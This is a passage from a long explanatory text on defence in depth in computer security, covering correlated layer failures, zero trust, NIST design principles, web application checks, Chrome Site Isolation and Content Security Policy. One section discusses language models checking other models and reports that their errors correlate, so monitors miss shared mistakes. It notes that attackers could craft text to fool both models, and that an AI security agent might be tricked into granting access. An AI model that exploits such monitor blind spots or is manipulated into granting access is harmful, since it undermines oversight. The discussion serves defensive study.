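The result changes if the inner layer is replaced with one of a different kind, so that the 10% of attacks that are hard for it are easy for the outer layer. Each layer still misses 91% of the attacks that are hard for it and 1% of the rest, or 10% on average. But only 0.19% of attacks now get past both layers, about 44 times fewer than with the first pair. This is also below the 1% expected if the layers failed independently, because the covariance between their failures is negative.

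A company buying two detection systems should therefore not simply take the two with the highest scores. Littlewood and Strigini note that published tests usually gave only an average score, which doesn't help in choosing a pair. They recommend testing by type of attack and also by conditions such as heavy network traffic, which can weaken both systems at once. They also give an upper limit that holds even if the layers don't fail independently. For any type of attack, the pair can't miss more than the layer that is better against that type misses. In the example with different weaknesses, one layer or the other misses only 1% of each type, so at most 1% of all attacks get through. For the pair with the same weakness, the limit is 10%, which is no better than having one layer.

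Isolating two layers from each other, with separate machines and separate teams, can be expected at best to make their failures independent. To do better, the designer has to know each layer's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity" and say each successive layer must be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. This is close to the strict rule for defence in depth, since a designer who assumes that the outer layer has failed must next ask which attacks would have made it fail.

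Diversity also has to match the threat. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which hold the top level of the system that translates names into network addresses. The servers are far apart, so one fire or flood will hardly ever hit all of them. If an attacker has to guess a different strong password for each server, the work is 13 times greater than for one. But distance doesn't help if all 13 run software with the same back door. And if breaking into any one server lets an attacker corrupt the whole set, each additional server gives the attacker another way in.

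These averages also depend on how often each kind of attack arrives, which the attacker controls. An attacker who learns which attacks are hard to stop will send only those. Against the two layers with the same weakness, the attacker's success rate then rises from 8.3% to 83%. Against the pair with different weaknesses, the best choice in the example succeeds only 0.91% of the time, because each layer easily stops the attacks that the other finds hard. A capable attacker will then look for an attack that is hard for both. Knight and Leveson's experiment used random inputs rather than ones chosen by an attacker, so it probably overstates how well two layers would resist a determined opponent.

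### How added layers can do harm

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial accidents, argued that an additional layer can even make a system more dangerous by hiding its faults. He called this the fallacy of defence in depth in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*. People can drive through Paris in the rush hour because they see their mistakes at once and correct them. But in a plant with several lines of defence, a worker can disable one by mistake and see no effect. The fault remains, perhaps for months, until it combines with others to cause an accident.

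Suppose, for illustration, that two layers each break once every 1,000 days, independently of each other. If staff find and repair each fault within a day, each layer is out of action 0.1% of the time, and both are out 0.0001% of the time. If each fault goes unnoticed for 100 days, each layer is out 10% of the time, and both are out 1% of the time. The layers break equally often in both cases, but the longer delay makes the system 10,000 times more likely to be defenceless at a given moment. This is why Rasmussen expected more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from making them rarer.

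The assumption that layers fail independently is also doubtful, because the same pressures act on everyone who maintains them. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had each made their own work cheaper or quicker, and none could see how the others had affected the ship's margin of safety. Rasmussen concludes that such disasters come from gradual drift under cost pressure, not from a coincidence of separate errors. In computing, a programmer might similarly give a database account wider permissions to get a late project working, and nobody would notice as long as the login check in front of it held.

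Scott Sagan made a broader case against adding protection in a paper about guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more of them. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could mean less security. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out three mechanisms from Sagan's paper:

- **Common-mode error.** Another aircraft engine helps if one stops, but it is also another engine that can catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, any new guard might be working for the terrorists. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one is about 5% with five guards and 18% with 20.
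- **Shirking.** People make less effort when they believe that somebody else will deal with the problem.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel well protected become overconfident and take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan built Sagan's reasoning into a computer simulation. Common-mode error made security fall as the number of guards grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is internally consistent, but the simulation's inputs were assumed rather than measured at real sites.

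Matthew Bunn, who studied nuclear security at Harvard, showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) how much Sagan's result depends on its assumptions. Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards together are 84% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, total effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Nobody had published data showing which curve was right. Bunn responds to the point about traitors by arguing that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 should make little difference, and that a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task.

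People who work on a security layer may shirk when they know other layers exist. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will also read a change may skim it. Sagan's point about traitors also applies to software, because a security product that runs with administrator rights on every machine is one more thing for an attacker to take over. Whether the product does more good than harm depends partly on those rights. A filter that can only block traffic adds less risk than a scanner that opens hostile files with full control of the computer.

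Extra layers also add complexity. Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can make even hardware less reliable overall, because there are more parts to fail. Every detection system also raises false alarms, and two systems that catch different attacks may well flag different legitimate requests too. If each independently wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 requests, staff have 1,990 alarms to check instead of the 1,000 from one system. Staff who face that every day may stop looking carefully, which brings back the problem of shirking.

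### Finding out whether the inner layer works

These objections are good reasons not to add a layer for its own sake. They are weaker against a layer that differs from those in front of it and is regularly tested. Bunn's answer to the missing data on guards was to measure their performance in the mock attacks, with harmless weapons, that American nuclear sites already had to undergo. He admits that guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk, so these exercises will understate how much they normally do.

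Software is easier to test because engineers can copy the system, switch off the outer layer and attack the inner one directly. This exposes hidden faults of the kind that worried Rasmussen, and frequent automatic tests shorten how long they last. But the results depend on which attacks the engineers use. In the worked example with two similar layers, the inner layer would miss 10% of a typical mix of attacks when tested alone, but 83% of the attacks that reached it in service. The engineers should therefore also test it with attacks that have beaten the outer layer, or at least report its results separately for each type of attack.

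Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. As with a single reactor barrier, confirming that a pair of layers fails only once in a million times would take millions of tests, and the result would apply only to the attacks tested.

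Once the system is in service, the team can record which layer stopped each attack. If the outer layer usually stops 990 of every 1,000 attacks and the inner one stops ten, a rise to 50 at the inner layer is a warning, even though no attack has succeeded. Either the outer layer has weakened or attackers have found a way past it. An alarm on the inner layer is therefore useful, and it answers Rasmussen's complaint by making failures of the outer layer visible. The count leaves out attacks that no layer detected, so an inner layer that records no attacks may have received none or may have failed to detect them. An occasional harmless test attack on that layer will show which.

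### When one language model checks another

Developers now often use one language model to check the work of another. This second layer is useful only to the extent that it recognises the first model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

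On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

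This measures something different from the covariance in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which depends on whether two layers fail on the same cases. A checking model that works out its own answer and compares it with the first model's lets a mistake through only if it is wrong on the same question and also wrong in the same way:

P(mistake passes) = P(checker is wrong | first model is wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both are wrong)

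Kim and colleagues' 60% is an estimate of the last factor. If the checker is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, it would approve 30% of those mistakes. If both models chose their wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%.

The effect appeared when the researchers used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Each marker gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It gave too little credit to more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a weaker, cheaper model to supervise a stronger one.

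Later work suggests that using different models helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, found that a vote among 15 models was right less often than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

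However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions. A majority vote overrides the correct models whenever they are outnumbered. It is also a strange rule for a security check, because an intruder should have to get past every layer, not just most of them. If any single model could block an answer, a wrong answer would pass only if all 15 accepted it. This rule would also block a great many good answers, because each model is sometimes wrong when the others are right.

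Kim and colleagues advise anyone who uses a model as a judge to measure its errors against known correct answers, separately for each model it judges. Their data consist of honest mistakes on exam questions and ratings of job applications. An attacker can write text meant to mislead both the first model and the checker, so their errors could overlap more under attack. Using a different company's model as the checker is a modest improvement on using a second copy of the first model. A check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, such as running the program the model wrote or looking up the law it cites, is likely to be a larger improvement.

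## Zero trust and the current standards, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 a group of corporate security specialists called the Jericho Forum began to argue that companies should stop relying on a secure perimeter around their networks, an approach it called de-perimeterisation. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces this to firewalls that were becoming hard to maintain as the volume and variety of traffic grew, and to the vulnerability of the networks behind them. The Jericho Forum's *Visioning White Paper* (2005) also gives a commercial motive, which was to let organisations trade and collaborate securely over open networks.

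*The Jericho Forum* (2005), a conference paper, describes a network in which every system protects itself against attacks from the network, so the firewall matters less and people can work from anywhere. A global service handles logins and permissions for all the servers, which saves a lot of duplicated work but makes every server depend on that service. Later designs have kept this trade-off.

The forum closed in 2013. Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for the standards body The Open Group, announced that the forum had accomplished its mission and that de-perimeterisation was now an established "fact". The idea may have been established by then, but many companies still trusted their internal networks.

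From 2014, Google published a series of papers on BeyondCorp, a system it had built for its staff after intruders broke into its corporate network in 2009. Employees reach internal applications through a proxy on the public internet, and access depends on who they are and which device they are using. Being in a Google office gives them no extra access. The login proxy that Google Cloud sells to its customers, with its signed tokens, grew out of this work.

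John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" for the general approach. NIST, the US standards agency, gave it an official definition in 2020 in *Zero Trust Architecture*. Under that definition, an organisation assumes its own network is compromised and trusts it no more than any other network. It decides each access request separately and grants the least privilege needed.

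NIST explains the change using the example of an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is treated as trusted. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust makes the zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

### One access decision

Suppose that an employee in human resources wants to open the staff database from a company laptop. In one common arrangement that NIST describes, this happens:

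1. A program on the laptop, called the agent, picks up the request and sends it to the policy administrator, a service that opens and closes connections.
2. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine, which makes the decision. The engine looks up the employee's permissions, whether the company owns the laptop and has kept its software up to date, and what the database requires, such as a second proof of identity. It may also use reports of current attacks.
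3. The engine approves or refuses the request and logs the result.
4. If the engine approves, the policy administrator sets up a connection between the agent and a gateway directly in front of the database. It may give them a network address and an encryption key for this session.
5. The agent and the gateway connect, and the employee starts work. The policy administrator closes the connection when the work is finished, when time runs out or when there is a security alert. It can also pause the session and make the employee log in again.

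Permission to use the staff database does not grant access to the payroll system next to it, which needs its own decision. The agent's reports can't be fully trusted, because an attacker who controls the laptop also controls the agent and may be able to make it misreport the laptop's condition. The gateway is on the other side of the trust boundary, so its refusal still takes effect when the laptop is compromised.

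The policy engine can either require every condition on a list or add up a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a correct password is worth 40 points, an up-to-date company laptop 30, the usual location 20 and the usual working hours 10, and that access requires more than 60. A thief who uses a stolen password on another computer, from a nearby connection during office hours, scores 70 and gets in. If the company laptop were required, the thief would fail. Scoring adapts faster to changing circumstances, which is why NIST favours it, but it lets one piece of evidence make up for the absence of another. Checks added into a score are therefore not separate layers, because an attacker doesn't have to get past each one.

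NIST also prefers an engine that takes account of each user's past activity. If somebody in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, a jump past 100 can raise an alarm, even though each request is within the person's permissions. An attacker who knows the normal range could still take 30 records a day, or 150 in a working week, so the check mostly slows such an attacker down.

### The layer that zero trust assumes has failed

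Zero trust applies the strict rule of defence in depth to the edge of the network. The designer assumes an attacker is already inside and builds a check at the resource that works even then. The approach doesn't specify how many layers there should be. A company has two layers if it keeps its firewall and adds gateways that don't rely on it, but only one, though better placed, if the gateways replace the firewall. NIST expects most organisations to run a mixture of perimeter defences and zero trust.

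The rule also applies to the new components, but the design follows it less thoroughly there. The database in the example communicates only with its gateway. If an attacker takes over the gateway, the architecture provides no further protection, and any that remains has to come from the database's own permissions. Some organisations have old systems that can't work with individual gateways, so they put one gateway in front of a whole data centre. An attacker who gets past that gateway reaches a network with few internal defences, like those of the 1990s but smaller.

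The policy engine and policy administrator are a bigger worry because every connection depends on them. NIST acknowledges that a compromised policy administrator could allow access to resources that the engine would not have approved, and that a human administrator with access to the rules could change them without permission. It recommends careful configuration, monitoring, and an audited log of every change. These measures make a failure less likely or easier to notice, but they don't add another layer to contain it. NIST also suggests running copies in several places in case an attack takes the service down, though the copies may all have the same flaw.

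Zero trust does much better at limiting the damage an attacker can do with an ordinary account. NIST concedes that somebody who steals a human resources employee's laptop and credentials may still get into the staff database. The thief cannot then reach the engineering systems just by being on the right network. Attackers will therefore look for the accounts with the most useful permissions, which they could identify from the stored access rules. NIST advises protecting the tool that holds those rules as strictly as anything else in the organisation.

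In 2020 NIST noted that organisations were starting to use artificial intelligence and other software agents to manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. It said that how these agents should prove their identity was an open issue. It also warned that an attacker who could interact with an agent might trick it into granting access. Distrusting the network does not prevent this, because the request comes from the agent itself and carries valid credentials.

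### What the standards ask for

Zero trust is a plan for an organisation's network. NIST's main guidance on designing systems in general is the two-volume SP 800-160. Ross, Winstead and McEvilley (2022) set out 30 design principles in the current first volume, *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, which replaced a 2016 edition. They warn readers not to treat the principles as rules for judging compliance, and add that the principles can conflict with one another.

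Under one of the 30, Defense in Depth, designers should put several barriers along the path that leads to a loss and should not rely on a single defensive element. Successive barriers should differ in kind and include technical, operational and organisational ones. The mechanisms should also be coordinated.

A poor design can fit all of this description. Suppose a web application accepts whatever username its login proxy puts in a header. The proxy and a firewall are technical barriers, a team that watches the logs is an operational one, and a policy on who may administer the proxy is an organisational one. The barriers are numerous and varied, and may even be coordinated, but an attacker who controls the proxy can still log in as anyone.

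The application falls short of another principle on the list, Self-Reliant Trustworthiness, under which an element should depend as little as possible on other elements for its own trustworthiness. The application relies entirely on the proxy to ensure that users see only their own records. Verifying a signed token from a separate login service reduces that dependence without removing it. Ross and colleagues treat self-reliance as relative to a specific set of requirements, so the improved application might be self-reliant for confidentiality even if it goes offline whenever the proxy does.

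The strictest wording is in the explanation of a third principle, Substantiated Trustworthiness, which requires evidence before trust. The principle includes mutual suspicion, which Schroeder worked out for time-sharing computers in 1972. The designer of each element assumes that the elements it interacts with will not perform as intended, because of a fault or a compromise, and works out how that would affect the element. The designer should also allow for the element's own failure, for instance by having it test itself at startup. This amounts to the strict rule for defence in depth, but it is broader because it applies in both directions between elements and covers accidents as well as attacks.

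A reader who looks up only "Defense in Depth" would miss it, although Ross and colleagues do link some of the ideas. They describe defence in depth as partly a form of Protective Failure, the principle that the failure of one element should neither cause an unacceptable loss nor set off another chain of events leading to one. They say defence in depth helps prevent unacceptable loss but does not stop a failure from starting a new chain. They also warn, as Rasmussen did, that badly designed layers can hide faults.

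### Compromise as the starting point

In the second volume, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) deal with systems that have to keep working while under attack. They include a principle called Assume Compromised Resources because attackers can control anything from a chip to a running service for a long time before anyone detects it, and some compromises may never come to light. They find the opposite assumption, that components are not malicious, especially common in connected devices and in computers that control physical equipment.

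Under this principle, the designer analyses what would happen if an attacker controlled a given component, rather than simply adding a barrier. The analysis covers how far and how quickly malicious software could spread, and how long the disruption would last. The designer then arranges the system to keep the harm small, including harm from one product or type of technology. The designer should therefore plan for ten servers with the same operating system to fail together as well as separately.

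Bodeau and Graubart, who helped write the volume, had published an earlier version at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2017), they trace the idea to ordinary security practice but think it matters more against advanced attackers, who are stealthy and persistent and can find new weaknesses. They argue that older security principles were mostly written for conventional attackers and focus on keeping them out. They don't expect any system to follow all of their own principles, because some conflict. For example, making a system easy to reconfigure can give attackers more places to target.

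In the second volume, layering is a separate principle, Layer Defenses and Partition Resources. Ross and colleagues write that a defence at one layer should prevent a compromise at an adjacent layer from spreading, and partitions should stop an attacker from moving sideways between systems. This is close to the strict rule, but one of their examples is using firewalls from different manufacturers to separate network zones. Two such firewalls are unlikely to share a programming error, but both may let through the same web traffic, like the NSA's nested firewalls.

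### The other definitions

US government agencies choose their protections from another NIST publication, SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision. Under its entry on defence in depth, PL-8(1), an organisation has to allocate its chosen controls to particular locations and layers and make sure they work in a coordinated and mutually reinforcing manner. A separate entry, PL-8(2), covers buying from different suppliers. An organisation could satisfy PL-8(1) with layers that all fail when the outermost one does, because "mutually reinforcing" controls can still depend on one another.

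OWASP's older list of ten principles, which Bodeau and Graubart reproduce, also treats layering and distrust as separate principles. Under defence in depth, OWASP favours several controls that approach a risk in different ways. Under "Don't trust services", it tells developers not to trust systems that outside organisations run. The list does not apply that distrust to the developer's own firewall or proxy.

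The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has a group of principles on reducing the impact of a compromise among its principles for digital services, which are also in Bodeau and Graubart's collection. It advises designers to build the service in segments, avoid functions that can run arbitrary queries on the data, and regularly rebuild components that have had wide access to data for a long time. It also warns against creating a "management bypass", a route for administrators that avoids the normal controls. The centre's later *Secure design principles* also emphasise the impact of compromise, and in its 2021 zero trust guidance the centre tells organisations not to trust any network, including their own.

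Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) comes closest to using "defence in depth" for the strict rule that each layer should be built as if the one in front of it had failed. It advises making each layer independently resilient and treats defence in depth as the result.

| Text | Several layers | Coordinated | Diverse | Not dependent on one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, PL-8(1) | Yes | Yes | In a separate entry | No |
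| Volume 1, Defense in Depth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only that no single element should be relied on |
| Volume 1, Self-Reliant Trustworthiness and mutual suspicion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Volume 2, Assume Compromised Resources | No | No | No | In effect, through the analysis of a compromise |
| NIST on zero trust | No | No | No | Of the network only |
| OWASP's ten principles | Yes | No | Yes | Of outside services only |
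| UK principles for digital services | Segments | No | No | Partly, through limits on damage |
| Google's 2020 book | Yes | Not central | Not central | Yes |

The requirement for coordination has some justification, because layers can interfere with each other and someone has to notice a conflict before they can solve it. For example, zero trust calls for encryption inside the network, but tools that look for attacks by reading traffic can't read it once it is encrypted. NIST suggests examining the addresses and other details that remain visible, and using machine learning to separate suspicious traffic from normal traffic.

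Coordinating the layers can also make them less independent. In volume 2, Ross and colleagues want designers to manage multiple defences consistently, so that contradictory settings don't leave a gap. The easy way is to control every layer from one console with one administrator's password, but an attacker who steals that password can switch them all off. It is safer to agree on the settings centrally and give each layer its own administrators and credentials, though this costs more and makes contradictory settings somewhat more likely.

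These definitions don't show whether a layer works. In *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson counts assurance, or good grounds for confidence in a system, among the hardest parts of the subject. In volume 1, Ross and colleagues quote Anderson on this and warn against "veneer security", their term for a function that seems to protect something without evidence that it does. One of their examples is compliance with standards when there is no other evidence. An organisation that has met PL-8(1) still needs to test its inner layer by attacking it with the outer layer switched off.

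### Where to stop

Volume 1's principle of Hierarchical Protection limits how much protection a designer must build between elements. Under it, an element need not be protected from elements that are more trustworthy than it is. Ross and colleagues give the example of an operating system's kernel, the central part that controls the computer's memory and hardware. The kernel must protect itself from the applications it runs, but they do not have to protect themselves from the kernel.

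This looks like a contradiction of the strict rule, and volume 2 treats it as one, listing Hierarchical Protection as incompatible with Assume Compromised Resources. Volume 2 refers to the 2016 edition of volume 1, but the 2022 edition still includes Hierarchical Protection.

If Hierarchical Protection means that the kernel will not fail, it is wrong, because attackers do take over kernels and can then control every application on the machine. But the principle also realistically describes what an application can do about a compromised kernel. Suppose a payroll program tries to check whether the kernel has been compromised. The kernel supplies the memory in which the program keeps its results and controls when its instructions run, so a compromised kernel can alter the answer. More code in the payroll program would give the designer more to maintain and add very little protection.

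NIST's zero trust guidance describes running approved applications in separate compartments on a laptop, such as virtual machines or containers, to protect them from a laptop that may be compromised. NIST seems to overlook that these compartments depend on the laptop they run on. A container uses the laptop's own kernel, so it can help protect an application against a malicious program running beside it, but not against an attacker who controls the kernel. Some processors can help by encrypting a program's memory so that the operating system cannot read it. The program's security then depends on the processor and its manufacturer.

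Hierarchical Protection is therefore more useful for deciding where to stop adding protection than for judging what is safe. Ross and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption and say that it creates weaknesses in the elements that rely on it. They also say that it depends on validated claims about the more trustworthy element, which hold only within limits. They give the example of a trusted employee who may turn out to be a malicious insider. Having power over other components also does not show that a component is trustworthy. A kernel has more power than any application, but it may contain millions of lines of code that nobody has fully checked.

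A designer should also ask whether the less trusted element can check the more trusted one. The payroll program can't usefully check its kernel, but a web application can check its login proxy by verifying a signature from a separate service. The application's designer therefore shouldn't use Hierarchical Protection to justify trusting the proxy's headers unchecked.

Stopping at the kernel also applies only to that machine, so the designer can still assume that the kernel has failed and ask what the attacker could reach next. The payroll server might hold only the current month's records, with older ones on another machine under different credentials. A separate bank system could require a second person to approve any large payment. These measures can't protect the payroll program once its kernel is compromised, but they protect the rest of the company's money and data. Hierarchical Protection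 and Assume Compromised Resources are therefore quite compatible.

The elements at the top of the hierarchy therefore need the most care. Ross and colleagues say that an element should be as trustworthy as the worst consequence of its failure requires, and that a system should have as few trusted elements as practicable. Under zero trust, the policy engine and policy administrator are near the top. Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, which Volume 1 includes but NIST's zero trust guidance does not spell out, can protect them. If two administrators must approve every change to the access rules, an attacker has to steal two sets of credentials. This does not help if the attacker takes over the policy engine's software, because that software enforces the two-approval rule.

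## Web applications built for a failed outer layer, 2008 to 2026

A web application usually has several layers between the internet and its data, and its developers decide how much each one relies on the layers in front of it. Suppose an online accounting service stores invoices for thousands of small businesses. A customer logs in and requests their own invoice, number 1042. An attacker logs in with another account and requests invoice 1043, which belongs to somebody else.

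### One request for an invoice

Both requests first reach a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that blocks requests resembling known attacks. As Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues explain in *WAFFLED* (2025), a typical rule specifies which part of the request to inspect, what pattern to look for and what to do if it matches. The request for invoice 1043 matches no attack pattern. It differs from the legitimate request by one digit, and the WAF has no record of which customer owns which invoice.

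A WAF can also miss attacks that its rules cover. It divides each request into parts before checking them, and the application later divides the same request using different software. Akhavani and colleagues sent 373,670 test requests through five WAFs on their default settings. Each request contained a standard attack, which they left unchanged while altering the formatting around it, such as the markers that separate form fields. They confirmed 1,207 bypasses, in which a WAF let the request through and the application's software then extracted the attack from it. Their detailed results show bypasses of every WAF except Amazon's.

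The rest of the application should therefore work as if there were no WAF. Routing code behind the WAF decides which part of the application will handle the request. It is convenient to check here that the sender has logged in, because one check can cover hundreds of pages. The handler that prepares the invoice page should still assume that the request skipped that check. It verifies the login session itself and takes the customer's number from the session, never from the request.

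The handler then calls the data-access code, which writes the database query. The developer of this code assumes that the handler has passed on hostile text and has forgotten to ask who owns the invoice. One query can deal with both:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

This is a parameterised query. The question marks are placeholders, and the program sends their values separately, so the database never interprets them as part of the command. The first value is the invoice number and the second is the customer number from the verified session, so the attacker's query for invoice 1043 finds no matching row. Putting the ownership check in the query also protects invoices that customers reach by other routes, such as a mobile app or a monthly export. If every handler had its own check, somebody would eventually write a handler without one.

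The database designer assumes that an attacker controls the application server, so the server's database account should reach only the data the application needs, which excludes staff salaries, for instance. But the application serves every customer, so a compromised server can still use the account to read every invoice. Preventing that would require something like the short-lived tickets Google uses to protect contacts.

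The application checks that it has connected to the real database server, then encrypts its traffic with the database in case somebody is listening on the internal network.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes an application send a request that the attacker could not send directly. For example, an application may fetch a customer's logo from a web address that the customer typed in. If an attacker enters the address of an internal machine instead, the application sends the request from a server that the internal network trusts. The application should check the address, and the layer behind that check should be built as if it had failed. An egress control can limit which machines the server may contact, and internal services can require proof of identity instead of trusting every request from inside the network.

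By the time the application sends a page to the customer's browser, hostile text may already be in the database despite the WAF and the handler, perhaps in the name of a business. The application therefore uses output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages so that the browser displays the text instead of running it as a script. If a developer forgets to encode one field, the page is open to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which the attacker's script runs in the browser of whoever opens the page and can request that person's invoices using a valid session. The server's login and ownership checks approve those requests because they come from the right customer's browser, so any remaining protection has to be in the browser.

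### Chrome and the hostile page

Browsers have to run code from strangers. Until about 2008, most of them did everything in one process with the user's full rights, so a flaw in the image-decoding code could let a web page install software on the computer. *A new approach to browser security* (2008), from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, explains that the developers thought perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size, so they added a sandbox for when something went wrong.

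In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis compare Chromium's design to privilege separation in OpenSSH. A rendering engine interprets web pages inside a sandbox, and the more privileged browser kernel handles files, the network and the screen. The browser kernel avoids interpreting hostile content where it can. To show a website's icon, for example, it downloads the image and hands it to the rendering engine, which returns a plain grid of pixels. To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues reviewed a year of known flaws in three other browsers. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, 38 were in parts that Chromium would have confined to the sandbox.

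The sandbox protected the user's files but not the user's accounts on other websites. Browsers follow a same-origin policy, under which a page from one site can't read data from another. In the 2008 design, only the rendering engine enforced this rule. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over the engine could obtain the cookies that keep users logged in to every website. The attacker could also read saved passwords. A customer of the accounting service who visited a malicious page could lose every invoice without the attacker leaving the sandbox. The developers chose this design because it kept the browser kernel simple and worked with existing websites.

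Ten years later Chrome began to treat the process that displays a page as hostile. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes two kinds of attacker. One has taken over that process and can lie to the rest of the browser, for instance by asking for cookies in another site's name. The other can't run arbitrary code but can read the process's memory. The Spectre attacks, which exploit the way modern processors save time by running instructions before it is clear they are needed, had made this possible without any bug in the browser.

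Site Isolation protects against both by keeping one site's data out of another site's process:

1. When a page loads, the main browser process works out which site it belongs to and puts it in a process locked to that site. If the page contains a frame from another site, such as an advertisement, the frame goes into a different process.
2. The main process keeps its own record of these locks. When a page process asks for cookies, saved passwords or stored data, the main process consults the record and ignores what the page process claims to be.
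3. A page process that is working properly never asks for another site's data. The main process can therefore treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the page process down.
4. A page may legitimately load images and scripts from other sites, and an attacker could use this to request an invoice as if it were an image. A filter in the browser's network code withholds responses that it can confirm are web pages or common data formats, so the invoice never enters the attacker's process.

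The third step is an alarm on an inner layer, like the one Google's engineers had in App Engine. It is reliable because legitimate traffic should never trigger it.

Chrome needed more processes, and therefore more memory, to do this. In tests on Windows users in October 2018, Reis and colleagues found that the median number of page processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Median memory use for the whole browser rose from 610 to 685 megabytes, with increases of between 9% and 13% across light and heavy users. The work took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code, largely because the old browser had assumed that all the frames of a page were in one process. Even the command to find a word on a page had to combine results from several processes.

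The Chrome team accepted this drawback partly because the alternatives were poor. Browser makers had made their clocks less precise to counter Spectre, which depends on measuring tiny delays, but attackers could build other clocks. Changes to the JavaScript compiler slowed some programs by up to 15% and still did not stop some variants of the attack. Once Site Isolation was on, Chrome removed the compiler changes and restored the precise clocks. This left Chrome with fewer layers against Spectre, but the remaining one did not depend on predicting how an attacker would read the memory.

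Researchers reported nine ways around the same-origin policy in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation blocked on desktop computers. These numbers are small, and Reis and colleagues expected researchers to turn to whatever the new design left exposed. Some already had, and the team received 14 reports of flaws that could expose images or other media from another site, because the filter lets such media through. Site Isolation also does not separate two addresses under the same registered domain, and it relies on the operating system to keep processes apart.

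According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, desktop Chrome has isolated all sites by default since version 67. Chrome on Android phones added site isolation in version 77, but only for sites where the user logs in. Mozilla began rolling out its version in Firefox in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quotes a Mozilla engineer who thought separate operating-system processes were the only way to protect memory against attacks like Spectre.

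### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant to stop a hostile script in the invoice page itself, which Site Isolation cannot do because the script is running in the right process for the right site. The application sends the browser a set of rules with each page, and the browser blocks scripts that break them. A traditional policy lists the domains from which scripts may come and bans inline scripts, which are written directly into the page. If output encoding fails and an attacker's script gets into the invoice, the browser should still block it.

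In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google (2016) say that CSP becomes useful only once the main protection has failed, and that applications must still encode their output. They tested whether policies on real websites would work in that situation. From a search index of roughly 100 billion pages, they collected 26,011 different policies, in use on about 1.7 million hosts. An attacker could bypass 94.72% of the policies. Because many hosts shared the same weak policies, CSP gave no protection against XSS on 99.34% of the hosts that used it.

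In 90.63% of these policies, developers had given up the protection entirely by allowing inline scripts or scripts from anywhere. This is understandable, because existing pages are full of inline code that a strict policy would break. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites a finding by Steffens and colleagues that 86% of sites could not deploy CSP without allowing inline scripts, because JavaScript on their pages kept adding inline code.

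The stricter policies often failed because of their lists of trusted domains. Of the 15 domains that developers listed most often for scripts, 14 hosted something that an attacker could use to run code. One common example was a service that returns a script calling whatever function the request names. An attacker can use such a service with just a request, without controlling the domain. These policies were meant to protect sites when output encoding failed, but they worked only if every file on every listed domain was harmless, which the people who wrote them had no practical way to check.

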